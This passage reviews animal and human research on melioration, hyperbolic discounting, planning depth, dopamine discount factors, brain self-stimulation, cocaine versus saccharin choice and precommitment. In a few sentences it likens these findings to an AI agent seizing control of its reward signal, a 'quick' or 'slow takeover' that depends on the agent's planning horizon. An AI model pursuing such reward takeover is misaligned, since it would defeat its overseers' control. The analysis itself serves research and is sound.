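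That loss of about 29 per cent is typical of real animals. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) reviews about half a dozen experiments of this kind, in which rats and pigeons lost between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. In a related experiment, pigeons settled somewhere between melioration and the best strategy. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations. A pigeon may give little weight to food half a minute away, or it may never notice that the interval key is more likely to deliver food after a break.

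### Coins that fall more slowly

Herrnstein and colleagues then tested people, who played for money on a computer. The screen showed a machine with two coin hoppers. In one version, each press of the left or right key released a one-cent coin, and the player had to wait for it to land before choosing again. The wait depended on r, the share of right-key presses in the last ten choices:

right coin: 4r + 2 seconds
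left coin: 4r + 4 seconds

A coin from the right key always lands two seconds sooner than one from the left. However, each right-key press adds 0.4 seconds to the wait for each of the next ten coins, or four seconds in total. A player who always presses right waits six seconds per coin and collects 150 coins in a 15-minute session. A player who always presses left waits four seconds and collects 225. Melioration leads to pressing the right key every time, which is the worst strategy.

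Someone who knows these rules would prefer the right key only if they discounted the future very steeply. If the player multiplies the importance of waiting by γ for each further coin, the right key is better only when γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰ is less than 5, so γ must be below about 0.87. At roughly five seconds per coin, the player would have to care half as much about a wait 25 seconds away as about an immediate one.

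Most players nevertheless behaved as if they discounted this steeply. They pressed the right key on almost 80 per cent of choices in the second half of the session. But when the keys affected the value of the coins instead of the wait, another group pressed right only about 30 per cent of the time. There, the right key paid 1.2 − 0.6r cents and the left key 0.9 − 0.6r cents, so each right-key press gained 0.3 cents immediately but lost 0.6 cents over the next ten choices.

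Both versions therefore offered the same exchange, one unit now for two units spread over ten choices, and had the same threshold for γ per choice. A fixed discount factor per choice can't explain why people did badly in one and much better in the other, although choices came faster in the second version, so ten of them took less time. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that players could track printed numbers more easily than durations. They also note that a player experiences a wait immediately but can spend the money only after the session.

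People also did worse when the payoffs depended on a longer run of past choices. In an experiment with 64 people and a different schedule of coin values, the best strategy was to press right about 86 per cent of the time, whereas melioration would lead to about 20 per cent. People averaged between 70 and 80 per cent when the last six choices counted, and between 60 and 70 per cent when the last twenty did. A longer run makes the effect of each choice harder to detect, but it also delays more of the loss, so this result fits both explanations.

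### Losing coins, and taking hints

In another experiment, meant to separate them, sixty-four people played the falling-coin game twice, once gaining each coin that fell and once losing it. In the losing game, the best strategy is to press right every time, because coins then fall every six seconds instead of every four. Players who simply wanted each coin to land quickly would therefore do badly in the first game and well in the second.

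When the last ten choices counted, players generally did badly in both games. In the losing game, most chose the coin that fell more slowly at that moment, which sped up their later losses. Players did slightly better in the losing game than in the gaining game, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Impatience to see a coin land therefore explained at most a small part of the poor performance.

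This design does not rule out discounting, though. Someone who cares only about the next few seconds also wants to postpone the next loss, and so makes the same mistake as someone who doesn't foresee the later losses.

The last experiment gave some players a hint about the falling-coin game. A medium hint said that repeated choices might change the speed of one or both dispensers, and a strong hint said which choice sped them up and which slowed them down. There were 12 people in each group. The numbers of coins below are what each group's average choices late in the session would earn over 15 minutes:

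| Hint | Right-key presses | Seconds per coin | Coins in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 5.7 | 157 |
| Medium | 73% | 5.5 | 165 |
| Strong | 40% | 4.8 | 188 |
| Best strategy | 0% | 4.0 | 225 |

The hint changed only what people knew, so the improvement shows that much of the original loss came from not foreseeing the consequences. But only three people with the strong hint came close to the best strategy, and two still meliorated. Several people who had a hint chose wrongly on more than a quarter of late trials, yet could state a reasonable rule afterwards. When the researchers asked people why they had ignored the hint, some had no clear answer and others said they hadn't fully believed it. The four researchers could not agree on whether these results strengthen a cognitive or a motivational explanation.

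Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, apply the same idea to choices spread over months or years, such as how often to exercise and how much to save or gamble. They argue that such choices can be predictably poor by the person's own preferences. For example, a single evening at the office hardly changes someone's family life, so the harm from many such evenings is easy to overlook.

### Melioration as a reasonable mistake

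*A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) reports four later experiments, in which people maximised when payoffs varied in size but meliorated when payoffs varied in probability. Practice without rewards helped people overcome melioration in the second case. A fixed indifference to later reward would not explain why practice helped.

Another attempt to help people was less successful. Neth, Sims and Gray (2005), in *Melioration despite more information*, gave people feedback on their performance in a similar task with uncertain payoffs. Nineteen of the 22 participants meliorated, regardless of the feedback they received.

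Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, asked whether people in such tasks have enough evidence to do better. Their 12 participants made 800 choices between two buttons, and each choice paid either 2 cents or nothing. If n of the last ten choices were of the maximising button, the chances of a reward were:

maximising button: (2/3) × n/10
meliorating button: 1/3 + (2/3) × n/10

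Pressing the meliorating button always adds 1/3 to the chance of a reward on the current choice. Pressing the other button adds 1/15 to the chance on each of the next ten choices, or 2/3 in total, so the exchange is one for two, as with the coins. A person who always maximised could expect to earn $10.67, and one who always meliorated $5.33.

The participants earned $7.72 on average and chose the maximising button 46 per cent of the time. Seven of them clearly favoured melioration and three clearly favoured maximising.

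Sims and colleagues then built a model of an ideal learner that starts without knowing how past choices affect payoffs. The payoffs might depend on any number of the most recent choices, from zero to ten. Ten choices can form 1,024 different sequences, and the learner has to discover that only the number of maximising choices matters. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and forgets nothing.

The researchers gave this learner the same choices and rewards that each participant had experienced. For roughly the first 200 trials, the most probable hypothesis was that past choices had no effect, which would make the meliorating button better. After 400 trials, the learner still wrongly predicted for about half of the participants that always meliorating would earn the most. Even all 800 trials did not provide enough data to determine with certainty how many past choices mattered.

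On this analysis, a person can care about total earnings and still meliorate. The people who maximised most and those who maximised least both chose almost as well as their own evidence allowed. Their evidence differed partly because they had made different choices.

However, Sims and colleagues took each person's choices as given and did not examine whether the person explored well. Someone who suspected the rule could have pressed one button fifty times and then the other fifty times. After the first ten presses of each run, the maximising button would have given a reward on about 27 of the next 40 presses, and the meliorating button on about 13. The learner's conclusions also depend on its initial assumptions, and Sims and colleagues acknowledge that it would do better if it initially gave more weight to the true rule.

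Their explanation works best for tasks with random payoffs. The falling-coin game had no random payoffs, yet people failed to maximise even after a strong hint. Sims and colleagues also cite a finding that people who scored higher on a measure of impulsivity meliorated more, which suggests that motivation matters. In another experiment they cite, people who had to hold something else in memory shifted towards immediate rewards, which suggests that keeping track of delayed effects takes mental capacity.

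### Preferences that reverse

In delay-discounting experiments, the subject doesn't have to discover a hidden rule. The experimenter offers a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later, and varies the amounts and delays. Many researchers describe the results with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward of size A after a delay D. The same curve, written with κ instead of k, made Lamont and colleagues' simulated agent procrastinate.

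With k = 0.1 per day, a choice between 60 units and 100 units ten days later works out as follows:

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 60 | Value of 100, ten days later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0 | 25.0 | Larger |
| 10 | 30.0 | 33.3 | Larger |
| 5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | Tie |
| 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | Smaller |

The person plans to wait for the larger reward but changes their mind when the smaller one is less than five days away. A constant γ is time consistent, so it cannot produce this reversal. Someone with a constant daily γ would plan to wait only if it were above about 0.95, and they would then keep to that plan.

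Both animals and people reverse their preferences in this way, according to the psychiatrist George Ainslie. People do so regularly when the reward is immediate comfort, such as relief from a loud noise, or when money rewards are delayed by weeks, months or years. They did not do so when they received small sums of money during an experimental session.

The noise experiments come closer to testing how much people care about the future, because relief is easy to foresee and people experience it at once. The experiments with long delays are harder to interpret, because a person who knows the amount and the date may still doubt that the payment will arrive, or have only a vague idea of what the money will be worth to them by then.

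Discount rates can also change with the task. Dickens, Caldas and colleagues, in *The Moveable Feast of Predictive Reward Discounting in Humans*, had 24 people play computer games of unknown length. Players could take a short path to a small reward or a longer path to a reward that was usually larger. The reward sizes changed slowly, and the researchers inferred each player's γ from the points at which the player switched paths. The average γ was between 0.55 and 0.6 when the long path took two steps, and between 0.75 and 0.9 when it took three.

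At γ = 0.6, a reward loses half its weight in less than one and a half steps, and each step lasted only a few seconds. Few people would plan that way outside the laboratory. The result suggests that people adjust how far ahead they look to suit the length of the task. If so, a measured γ doesn't reflect a fixed preference for early reward. The evidence is modest, because the correlation between γ and average path length across individual players was only 0.18 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The method also can't distinguish a player who ignores a later reward from one who doesn't expect it, because both switch at the same point.

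### Jays that look impatient in one task and patient in another

An animal in a discounting experiment usually makes hundreds of choices in a row, so researchers can also judge it by the food it collects per minute. Stephens and Anderson (2001), in *The Adaptive Value of Preference for Immediacy*, gave blue jays the same amounts and delays in two arrangements. In the first, the bird chose between a small, early reward and a large, late one. In the second, which resembled foraging in a patch, the bird first received the small amount and then either stayed for more or left to begin again.

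To see why the arrangement matters, suppose the small reward is 2 pieces of food after 10 seconds and the large one is 4 pieces after 60 seconds, with a 60-second pause before each trial. The small reward gives 2 pieces every 70 seconds, or 1.7 per minute. The large one gives 4 every 120 seconds, or 2.0 per minute, so it is better in the long run.

Now consider a bird that compares only the food per second between its choice and its next meal:

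| Arrangement | Option | Next food | Pieces per minute until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | Small reward | 2 pieces after 10 seconds | 12.0 |
| Two-way choice | Large reward | 4 pieces after 60 seconds | 4.0 |
| Patch | Leave | 2 pieces after 70 seconds | 1.7 |
| Patch | Stay | 2 more pieces after 50 seconds | 2.4 |

An animal following this rule wrongly takes the small reward in the two-way choice. In the patch, the rule correctly leads the bird to stay. This holds for any amounts and delays of this kind, because the long-run rate from staying is a weighted average of the two rates in the patch rows. Staying therefore gives a higher long-run rate than leaving exactly when the extra food comes at a higher rate than the food after leaving.

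The jays made more short-sighted choices in the two-way choice than in the patch, and a single short-term rule could explain both results. A rule that ignores everything after the next meal can therefore serve a wild bird well, because foraging birds often have to decide whether to stay or move on. The experiment shows that preferring the early reward in one task is poor evidence of general impatience. It does not show whether a jay disregards what follows its next meal or fails to anticipate it.

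### Delays after the reward

Experimenters often add a pause after the small, early reward so that every trial lasts the same time and an animal can't collect food faster by choosing that reward. Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013), in *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, questioned whether monkeys take the pause into account.

Suppose every trial lasts 10 seconds. The monkey can have 2 units of juice after 1 second, followed by a 9-second pause, or 3 units after 6 seconds, followed by a 4-second pause. The larger reward is clearly better, at 3 units per trial against 2. But if the monkey counts only a fraction w of any time after the reward, it compares

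2/(1 + 9w) with 3/(6 + 4w)

and the small reward appears better whenever w is below about 0.47. With w = 0.25, for instance, the two rates appear to be 0.62 and 0.43 units per second. The monkey is trying to get as much juice per second as possible and gives no less weight to later juice, yet an experimenter would record it as impatient.

Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys responded to the length of the pause but greatly underestimated it. When the researchers made the pause more noticeable, the monkeys chose the larger, later reward more often.

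Of the animal experiments here, this one comes closest to separating the two explanations. Making a pause more noticeable helps an animal take it into account, but gives it no obvious reason to care more about later juice. So the shift in choices suggests that the monkeys' apparent discounting comes partly from misjudging time. They might still value delayed juice less than immediate juice if they judged time perfectly.

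### Patient agents with blurred forecasts

People might show a similar pattern because they find distant outcomes harder to predict. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson developed this idea in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). The agent in their model is perfectly patient, but it predicts how much it would enjoy each possible outcome by imagining it, and the error in these predictions grows with the delay.

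A sensible agent does not take a noisy prediction at face value. It combines the prediction with its prior expectation, meaning what it would expect of such outcomes in general, and relies less on the prediction when the noise is greater. If the prior expectation is zero, the best estimate is

estimate = prediction × 1/(1 + ct)

Here t is the delay, and c is the variance of the noise added per unit of delay, divided by the variance of the outcomes. This is the hyperbolic formula with c in place of k.

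Let c be 0.1 per day. An agent that imagines a benefit of 60 today and one of 100 in ten days estimates them at 60 and 50, so it chooses the first. If the same imagined benefits are 20 and 30 days away, it estimates them at 20 and 25, so it chooses the second. These choices match those in the table of preference reversals, even though the agent gives every day equal weight.

The match depends on the prior expectation being zero. If the agent expects such outcomes to be worth 40 on average, it moves its estimates towards 40. The benefit of 100 in ten days becomes 40 + 0.5 × 60, or 70, and the agent waits for it. It also overestimates poor outcomes that are far away. A benefit it imagines as 20 in ten days becomes 30, an increase that discounting could never produce.

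Ordinary choices between an early and a late reward can't distinguish this agent from a hyperbolic discounter, but other evidence could. The agent should appear more patient about outcomes it can predict well, such as those similar to ones it has experienced. It changes its mind only because its forecast has changed, which is compatible with time consistency. It therefore has no reason to pay for a device that would tie it to its earlier plan, while a hyperbolic discounter who foresees a reversal might pay for one.

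The model is more convincing for a decision about whether to start a course, where people have to imagine what the qualification will be worth to them, than for a choice between $60 today and $100 next week. In the second case they already know the amounts, and it is less obvious why their forecast should become so uncertain within a week.

### Measuring how deep people plan

Researchers can measure foresight directly with tasks in which later rewards follow within seconds and clearly count towards the total. The difficulty is then working out what each choice will lead to. With K options at each of N steps, there are K^N possible sequences, so two options over eight steps give 256.

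Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had people plan short routes between six states, with gains and losses along the way. The best route sometimes began with a large loss that led to an even larger gain. Participants often avoided such routes, and the researchers concluded that participants stopped considering a sequence once it reached a large loss. This is called pruning because it removes a whole branch from the tree of possible plans.

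In the researchers' model, a person imagines one move at a time and has some chance of stopping after each:

value of a move = its gain or loss + (chance of continuing) × value of the best next move

The chance of continuing works like a discount factor, but it can be lower after a large loss. For example, one route loses 70 and then gains 140, while another loses 20 twice. If the chance of continuing is always 0.8, the first route is worth −70 + 112 = 42 and the second is worth −20 − 16 = −36, so the person takes the first. If the chance falls to 0.2 after a large loss, the first route is worth −70 + 28 = −42 and the second is still worth −36, so the person takes the second and ends up with −40 instead of 70.

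People pruned even when they lost a great deal by it, and an ordinary dislike of losses did not fully explain the effect. A person who just cared less about later gains would discount them after small losses too. The experiment is therefore good evidence of limited foresight, although people's choices are only indirect evidence of what they considered.

People can also adjust how far ahead they look. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people traced a path through discs scrolling down a touchscreen and earned more for larger discs. People seemed to plan several steps ahead, and when planning became difficult they looked less far ahead or updated their plans less often, rather than calculating less precisely.

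The review also describes a model called plan-until-habit. It searches forward to a certain depth and then relies on values learned from experience, much as a Go program evaluates the position where its search stops. The model reproduces the finding that people plan less deeply under time pressure.

Games make it possible to study longer plans. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a version of noughts and crosses in which two players try to get four in a row on a 4 × 9 board. The game has about 12 million billion positions in which play can continue, far too many to search in full. They fitted a model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by their visible patterns, extends the most promising lines of play and sometimes overlooks a pattern. As players became more expert, the fitted model searched deeper and overlooked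 fewer patterns.

Experts and novices are both trying to win the same game, so the difference between them is more likely to be foresight than how much they value winning. But the depth is an estimate from the model, and players may also stop searching because thinking takes effort, even when they could look further ahead.

Chess offers some evidence for this last possibility. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online games, which used a chess program to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the move in each position. Players spent longer on positions where it would help more, and this tendency was greater in stronger players. Researchers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether stronger players also search more deeply. An early study found no difference between strong and weak players' descriptions of their thinking. In some later experiments, time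 pressure and distracting tasks harmed experts' play more than novices', which suggests that experts depend more on search.

Brain recordings offer another way to study lookahead in animals, which can't describe their plans. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places. When the rat pauses at a fork in a maze, these cells fire in sequence, as though it were moving along the paths ahead, and the sequences closely match the route it then takes. This is fairly direct evidence that rats represent what lies a short way ahead, but it doesn't show how much they value what they find there.

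### Neurons with different discount factors

The value a brain gives to later reward may not depend on a single discount factor. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond when an animal receives more reward than it expected, or a cue that promises reward. Many researchers interpret this response as a prediction error, the signal that reinforcement learning algorithms use to update their estimates:

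prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

Standard models use one value of γ for every neuron. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset et al., 2025) reports that dopamine neurons recorded in mice appeared to discount at different rates. A neuron that discounted steeply in one of the study's two tasks tended to do so in the other, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa et al., 2025) also reports a range of discount rates in mice, along with differences in how neurons responded to the size of a reward.

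This variety preserves information that a single discount factor would lose. If a neuron with γ = 0.9 signals a value of 7.29, the reward could be 7.29 now, 8.1 after one step or 10 after three. Suppose a second neuron, with γ = 0.5, signals 1.25 for the same reward. The ratio of the second signal to the first is (0.5/0.9)^t, where t is the delay. Here the ratio is 0.171, so the delay must be three steps and the reward must be 10.

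Sousa and colleagues did something similar with real recordings. Using less than half a second of neural activity after a cue, they could estimate how large the coming reward would be and when it would arrive. The estimated times were also related to when the mice began to act as if they expected the reward. This suggests that a mouse's brain can represent a delayed reward quite well even though some of its neurons barely respond to it. The recordings do not distinguish how much a mouse cares about later rewards from how far ahead it foresees them, because they measure learning signals and not how the mouse weighs one reward against another.

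Machine-learning researchers had already tried learning over several horizons at once. Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built an agent that discounts hyperbolically while still using standard learning methods, which assume a constant γ. The approach relies on a mathematical fact. If an agent calculates a reward's discounted value for every γ between 0 and 1 and takes the average, the result is

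average of γ^D = 1/(1 + D)

This is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. A reward keeps half its weight after one step, a quarter after three and a tenth after nine. Low values of γ contribute almost nothing after the first few steps, so the average falls quickly at first and then slowly.

A brain that averaged its neurons' signals in this way could therefore produce preference reversals even though each neuron discounted at a constant rate, but this does not show that mice do so. Fedus and colleagues also found that learning values over several horizons often improved Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, whether or not it used hyperbolic discounting to choose its actions. A mouse could likewise benefit from having neurons with many discount factors even if it relied on only some of those neurons when choosing.

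## Animals and people with direct access to reward

Brain stimulation and addictive drugs are the nearest natural counterpart to taking over a reward signal, because they can directly produce a dopamine response like the one food normally causes. A pure reward maximiser with access to either should choose it over ordinary rewards, unless it would lose more reward later than it gained and looked far enough ahead to take that loss into account.

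### Rats that stimulate their own brains

The psychologist James Olds noticed the effect of brain stimulation while a rat was moving around an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), a hand-held button sent quarter-second bursts of current into the rat's brain, and the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received one. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then reported that rats would press a lever to stimulate themselves, some of them hundreds of times an hour. The effect depends on where the electrode is placed. In an early survey of 76 points in rats' brains, rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 points and avoided the current at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 had no motivational effect.

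Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) provide the best-known evidence that rats will choose stimulation over food, in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Their rats could press a lever for food during only one hour a day. During that hour, a second lever gave brain stimulation, and some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed it so much that they starved.

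These rats did not maximise their long-run reward, even if stimulation was the only thing they valued. A rat that wanted as much stimulation as possible over its lifetime would have eaten enough to stay alive. Their choice resembles the quick, harmful takeover that only short-sighted agents prefer. The schedule made the conflict between stimulation and food unusually severe, because every minute at the stimulation lever used up part of the only hour in which the rat could eat.

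*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* disputes the conclusion that stimulation overrides the need to eat. Rats received continuous stimulation of a major reward pathway for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then increased. The paper presents this as a clear refutation, but the rats never had to choose between stimulation and food. The result suggests that stimulation doesn't simply abolish appetite, so the starving rats may still have been hungry when they pressed the lever for stimulation instead of the one for food.

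Rats do not always prefer stimulation to food. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) found that rats distinguished between levels of stimulation better than between numbers of sugar pellets, and took part more readily when working for stimulation. But when the rats could choose between stimulation and sugar, they either preferred sugar or had no clear preference.

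How hard a rat works is a poor measure of how much reward it receives. In *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit*, Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010) point out that a rat may work harder because the reward seems stronger or because the effort seems less demanding. Standard methods cannot distinguish these two causes.

Stimulation may also make a rat hungry. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that depriving rats of food often greatly increased self-stimulation. A starving rat might therefore press for stimulation partly because it is hungry. *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, which used laser light to activate neurons, found a weaker connection. Rats that ate more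 during stimulation did not reliably stimulate themselves more, although a test on about 25 rats could have missed a moderate relationship.

Finally, the current might change the brain's prediction error instead of its reward. If each press raised the reward by 1, the rat's estimate of the value of pressing would rise to match and then stop, whereas raising the prediction error by 1 with each press would keep the estimate rising even if the reward stayed the same.

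### Sweet water or cocaine

If a rat can take a drug but has little else to do, its drug taking doesn't show whether it prefers the drug to ordinary rewards. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let each rat choose between two levers eight times a day. One lever injected 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats sampled each lever twice before choosing, so they knew what both offered.

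Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred saccharin to cocaine. Thirst did not explain this, because rats preferred cocaine to plain water. Raising the cocaine dose to 1.5 mg, half the amount that causes convulsions, made no difference. The preference for saccharin grew stronger when each reward required eight lever presses instead of two.

Heavy use did not reverse the preference either. Eleven rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their intake rose from about 7 to 26 mg a day, an increase that researchers treat as a sign of addiction. After ten days of choosing between the two levers, none of them preferred cocaine.

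The finding does not extend to every drug or species. According to *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013), rats with long access to heroin chose it over sweet water more often. Lenoir and colleagues cite experiments in which most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even when they lost a lot of weight. In another experiment, all the monkeys preferred the highest dose to a sugar pellet.

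Later research suggests that timing explains much of the rats' preference for sweet water. Lenoir and colleagues estimated from the rats' first visible reaction that injected cocaine took about six seconds to act. They then delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, and the rats still preferred it. But dopamine measurements indicate that the drug's effects take tens of seconds to develop. When researchers occasionally withheld an expected dose, rats waited about 44 seconds on average before pressing again, which suggests they had learned to expect a long delay.

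The researchers then added equal delays of up to 60 seconds to both cocaine and sweet water, and the rats shifted their choice to cocaine. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose cocaine is worth 1.8 times as much as sweet water but takes effect 45 seconds later, and k is 0.1 per second (these values are only illustrative):

| Added delay | Value of sweet water | Value of cocaine | Choice |
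|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.33 | Sweet water |
| 18 seconds, sweet water only | 0.36 | 0.33 | Sweet water |
| 60 seconds, both | 0.14 | 0.16 | Cocaine |

As with other preference reversals, a constant γ could not produce the switch.

On this interpretation, most rats turned down cocaine because they were short-sighted. A delay of less than a minute stopped them from choosing a stronger reward, just as a short horizon keeps an agent from attempting a slow takeover. Monkeys may be less sensitive to such delays. In one experiment, three rhesus monkeys accepted relatively long delays to get cocaine instead of immediate food.

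### Company instead of drugs

Rats may also choose social contact over drugs. Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, let rats press one lever for a drug or a second lever to open a door and spend time with another rat. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary by the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that the rats chose to open the door more than 90 per cent of the time. These included rats that had taken methamphetamine for many days and showed behaviour resembling human addiction.

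The experiment also compared rats that gave up methamphetamine for company with rats that lost access to it. After 1, 15 and 45 days without the drug, the researchers counted each rat's presses on the lever that had once delivered it. Among rats that had lost access, females went from about 25 presses in half an hour to 38, and males from about 15 to the low thirties. Among those that had chosen company, both sexes made about 20 presses on days 1 and 15 and about 26 on day 45. Freely choosing company therefore had a different effect from losing the drug, although the rats that chose company had also spent time with another rat.

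This preference for company also has limits. Venniro and colleagues found that delaying or punishing the social reward weakened its protective effect, by an amount that did not depend on how addicted the rat appeared to be. In a later experiment with cocaine, Venniro, Panlilio and colleagues (*The protective effect of operant social reward on cocaine self-administration*, 2021) found that the effect depended on how long the rats had to wait for company and how hard they had to work for it.

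Brain stimulation and company may act on some of the same neurons. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats will work to stimulate the neurons that become active when they meet young rats. An animal that chooses company over a drug may therefore still be choosing the option that produces more internal reward. These experiments show that rats don't always choose direct chemical reward over ordinary rewards, but they don't show that rats want something other than reward.

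### How many dependent people stop

Population surveys suggest that most people who become dependent on a drug eventually stop being dependent. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a large US survey to estimate the chance of this over a lifetime:

| Drug | Stop being dependent at some point | Years until half have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 84% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 91% | 14 |
| Cannabis | 97% | 6 |
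| Cocaine | 99% | 5 |

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues from such data that addiction is a disorder of choice. In his account, most people with addictions quit without treatment, often because of their families, jobs or finances, so their drug use must still respond to its consequences.

Others object that the surveys overstate recovery. The surveys miss people who have died and many who are in prison, and they rely on respondents' memories of when their problems began and ended. The lifetime figures also hold only if people who are still dependent recover at the same rate as those before them. Someone can stop meeting the criteria for dependence while still using the drug, and may relapse later. Many clinic patients relapse repeatedly, but clinic patients are more likely than other users to have severe problems or another psychiatric disorder. The surveys are therefore better evidence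 about typical users, while clinic samples are better evidence about the worst affected.

Even allowing for these problems, the data are hard to reconcile with the idea that continued use always makes a drug harder to quit. But they do not show that quitting is easy, since half of those dependent on alcohol took more than a decade to quit.

### Two accounts of addiction

If addiction comes from steep discounting, a drug is attractive because its reward is quick and most of its harm comes later. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 10 now and causes a loss of 50 in 100 days. With a constant daily discount factor γ, a person takes it if 50 × γ¹⁰⁰ is less than 10, which is true when γ is below about 0.984. A more patient person, whose γ is above this threshold, refuses it even if they expect the same pleasure and harm.

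This account predicts that people with addictions should discount future rewards more steeply than others, and that the timing of alternatives should strongly affect drug use. Several experiments support the first prediction, but they don't establish whether steep discounting comes before addiction. Drug use might make people more impatient, or poverty and uncertainty might make both impatience and drug use more likely. The rat experiments support the second prediction, but they used delays of seconds, whereas people's decisions about drugs involve consequences months or years away.

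Steep discounting alone does not explain why drug use escalates. If a person's discount factor γ and the drug's effects stay the same, the drug should be no more tempting after the hundredth dose than after the first.

The neuroscientist David Redish proposed a different mechanism in 2004. In ordinary learning, the prediction error shrinks as an animal learns what to expect. If a reward is always 10 and each experience corrects a tenth of the error, the estimate reaches 6.5 after ten experiences and 9.9 after about fifty, then stays close to 10. Redish assumed that a drug adds an amount D to the prediction error by acting directly on dopamine, and that learning can never cancel this addition:

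prediction error = the larger of (ordinary prediction error + D) and D

The error after a dose is therefore never less than D. With D = 1 and the same learning rate, each dose raises the estimated value by at least 0.1, so the estimate rises by at least 10 over 100 doses and at least 100 over 1,000. Lowering γ does not stop this growth, because the minimum error is D for any discount factor. The agent has learned to expect a reward far larger than the one it gets, which is different from being short-sighted about a real reward.

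Redish's model explains escalation and predicts that drug users become less and less sensitive to prices and alternatives. The heroin results fit that trend, but Lenoir and colleagues argue that their results contradict models in which the value of cocaine keeps rising above that of other rewards. Their rats still chose saccharin after 18 days of heavy cocaine use. The delay before cocaine takes effect weakens this objection, since discounting could offset some growth in the drug's value. But if that value grew without limit, it would eventually outweigh the discounting from any fixed delay.

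Redish's model also leads to a more specific prediction about blocking. In blocking, an animal that already knows that a light predicts food learns little about a tone played with the light, because the food causes no new prediction error. In Redish's model, a drug always causes a prediction error, so an animal given a drug instead of food should still learn about the tone. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in rats in 2007 and found that blocking occurred, contrary to the prediction.

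The evidence therefore counts against unlimited growth in learned value, but not against the weaker claim that drugs distort learning. Such distortion could occur alongside steep discounting. An animal might overestimate a drug's value because of the drug's effect on dopamine, then give too little weight to the harms because they come later.

### Removing a temptation in advance

People sometimes precommit, which means giving up an option that they know they would otherwise take. For example, they pay into accounts with withdrawal penalties or use websites that transfer their money to someone else if they miss a goal. *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2010) works out which kinds of discounting can produce precommitment.

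Their simulated agent faced a choice between 10 units of reward after 1 step and 50 units after 50 steps. A hundred steps earlier, it could remove the smaller reward from that later choice. The table compares their hyperbolic agent, which had k = 1, with an agent that uses a constant γ of 0.96:

| Discounting | When it compares them | Value of 10 | Value of 50 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
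| Constant γ | At the choice | 9.6 | 6.5 | Smaller |
| Constant γ | 100 steps earlier | 0.16 | 0.11 | Smaller |
| Hyperbolic | At the choice | 5.0 | 0.98 | Smaller |
| Hyperbolic | 100 steps earlier | 0.10 | 0.33 | Larger |

For the agent with a constant γ, evaluating the choice 100 steps earlier multiplies both values by γ¹⁰⁰ and leaves their order unchanged. If the agent prefers the smaller reward, it does so at both times and has no reason to remove that option. An agent with a higher γ might prefer the larger reward, but it would then choose that reward even with the smaller one available. In either case, giving up even a little reward to remove the smaller option would be a waste.

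The hyperbolic agent prefers the larger reward when the choice is far away, but it can foresee that it will probably take the smaller one. If it were certain to take the smaller one, it would give up to 0.23 units of reward now to prevent that. Its preference changes about ten steps before the choice, so an offer to remove the temptation must come earlier than that.

An agent that discounts hyperbolically may still never precommit, depending on how it applies the formula. Three of the four models that Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested never did. One of these three first values the rewards from the point of choice, at 5 for the smaller and 0.98 for the larger. It then discounts both values over the 100 steps before the choice, which divides each by 101 and leaves the smaller reward ahead. The agent's preference changes only if it applies the formula once to each reward's whole delay.

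The fourth model does this by averaging many evaluators, each with its own constant γ. Suppose there are only two, one with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.97. At the choice, the first values the smaller reward at 5.0 and the second values it at 9.7, an average of 7.4. The first gives the larger reward almost no value and the second values it at 10.9, an average of 5.5, so the agent prefers the smaller reward. Twenty steps earlier, the evaluator with γ = 0.5 gives both rewards almost no value, so the other evaluator's ranking determines the agent's preference. The averages are then 2.6 for the smaller reward and 3.0 for the larger, so the agent prefers the larger reward, even though each evaluator ranks the two rewards the same way at both times.

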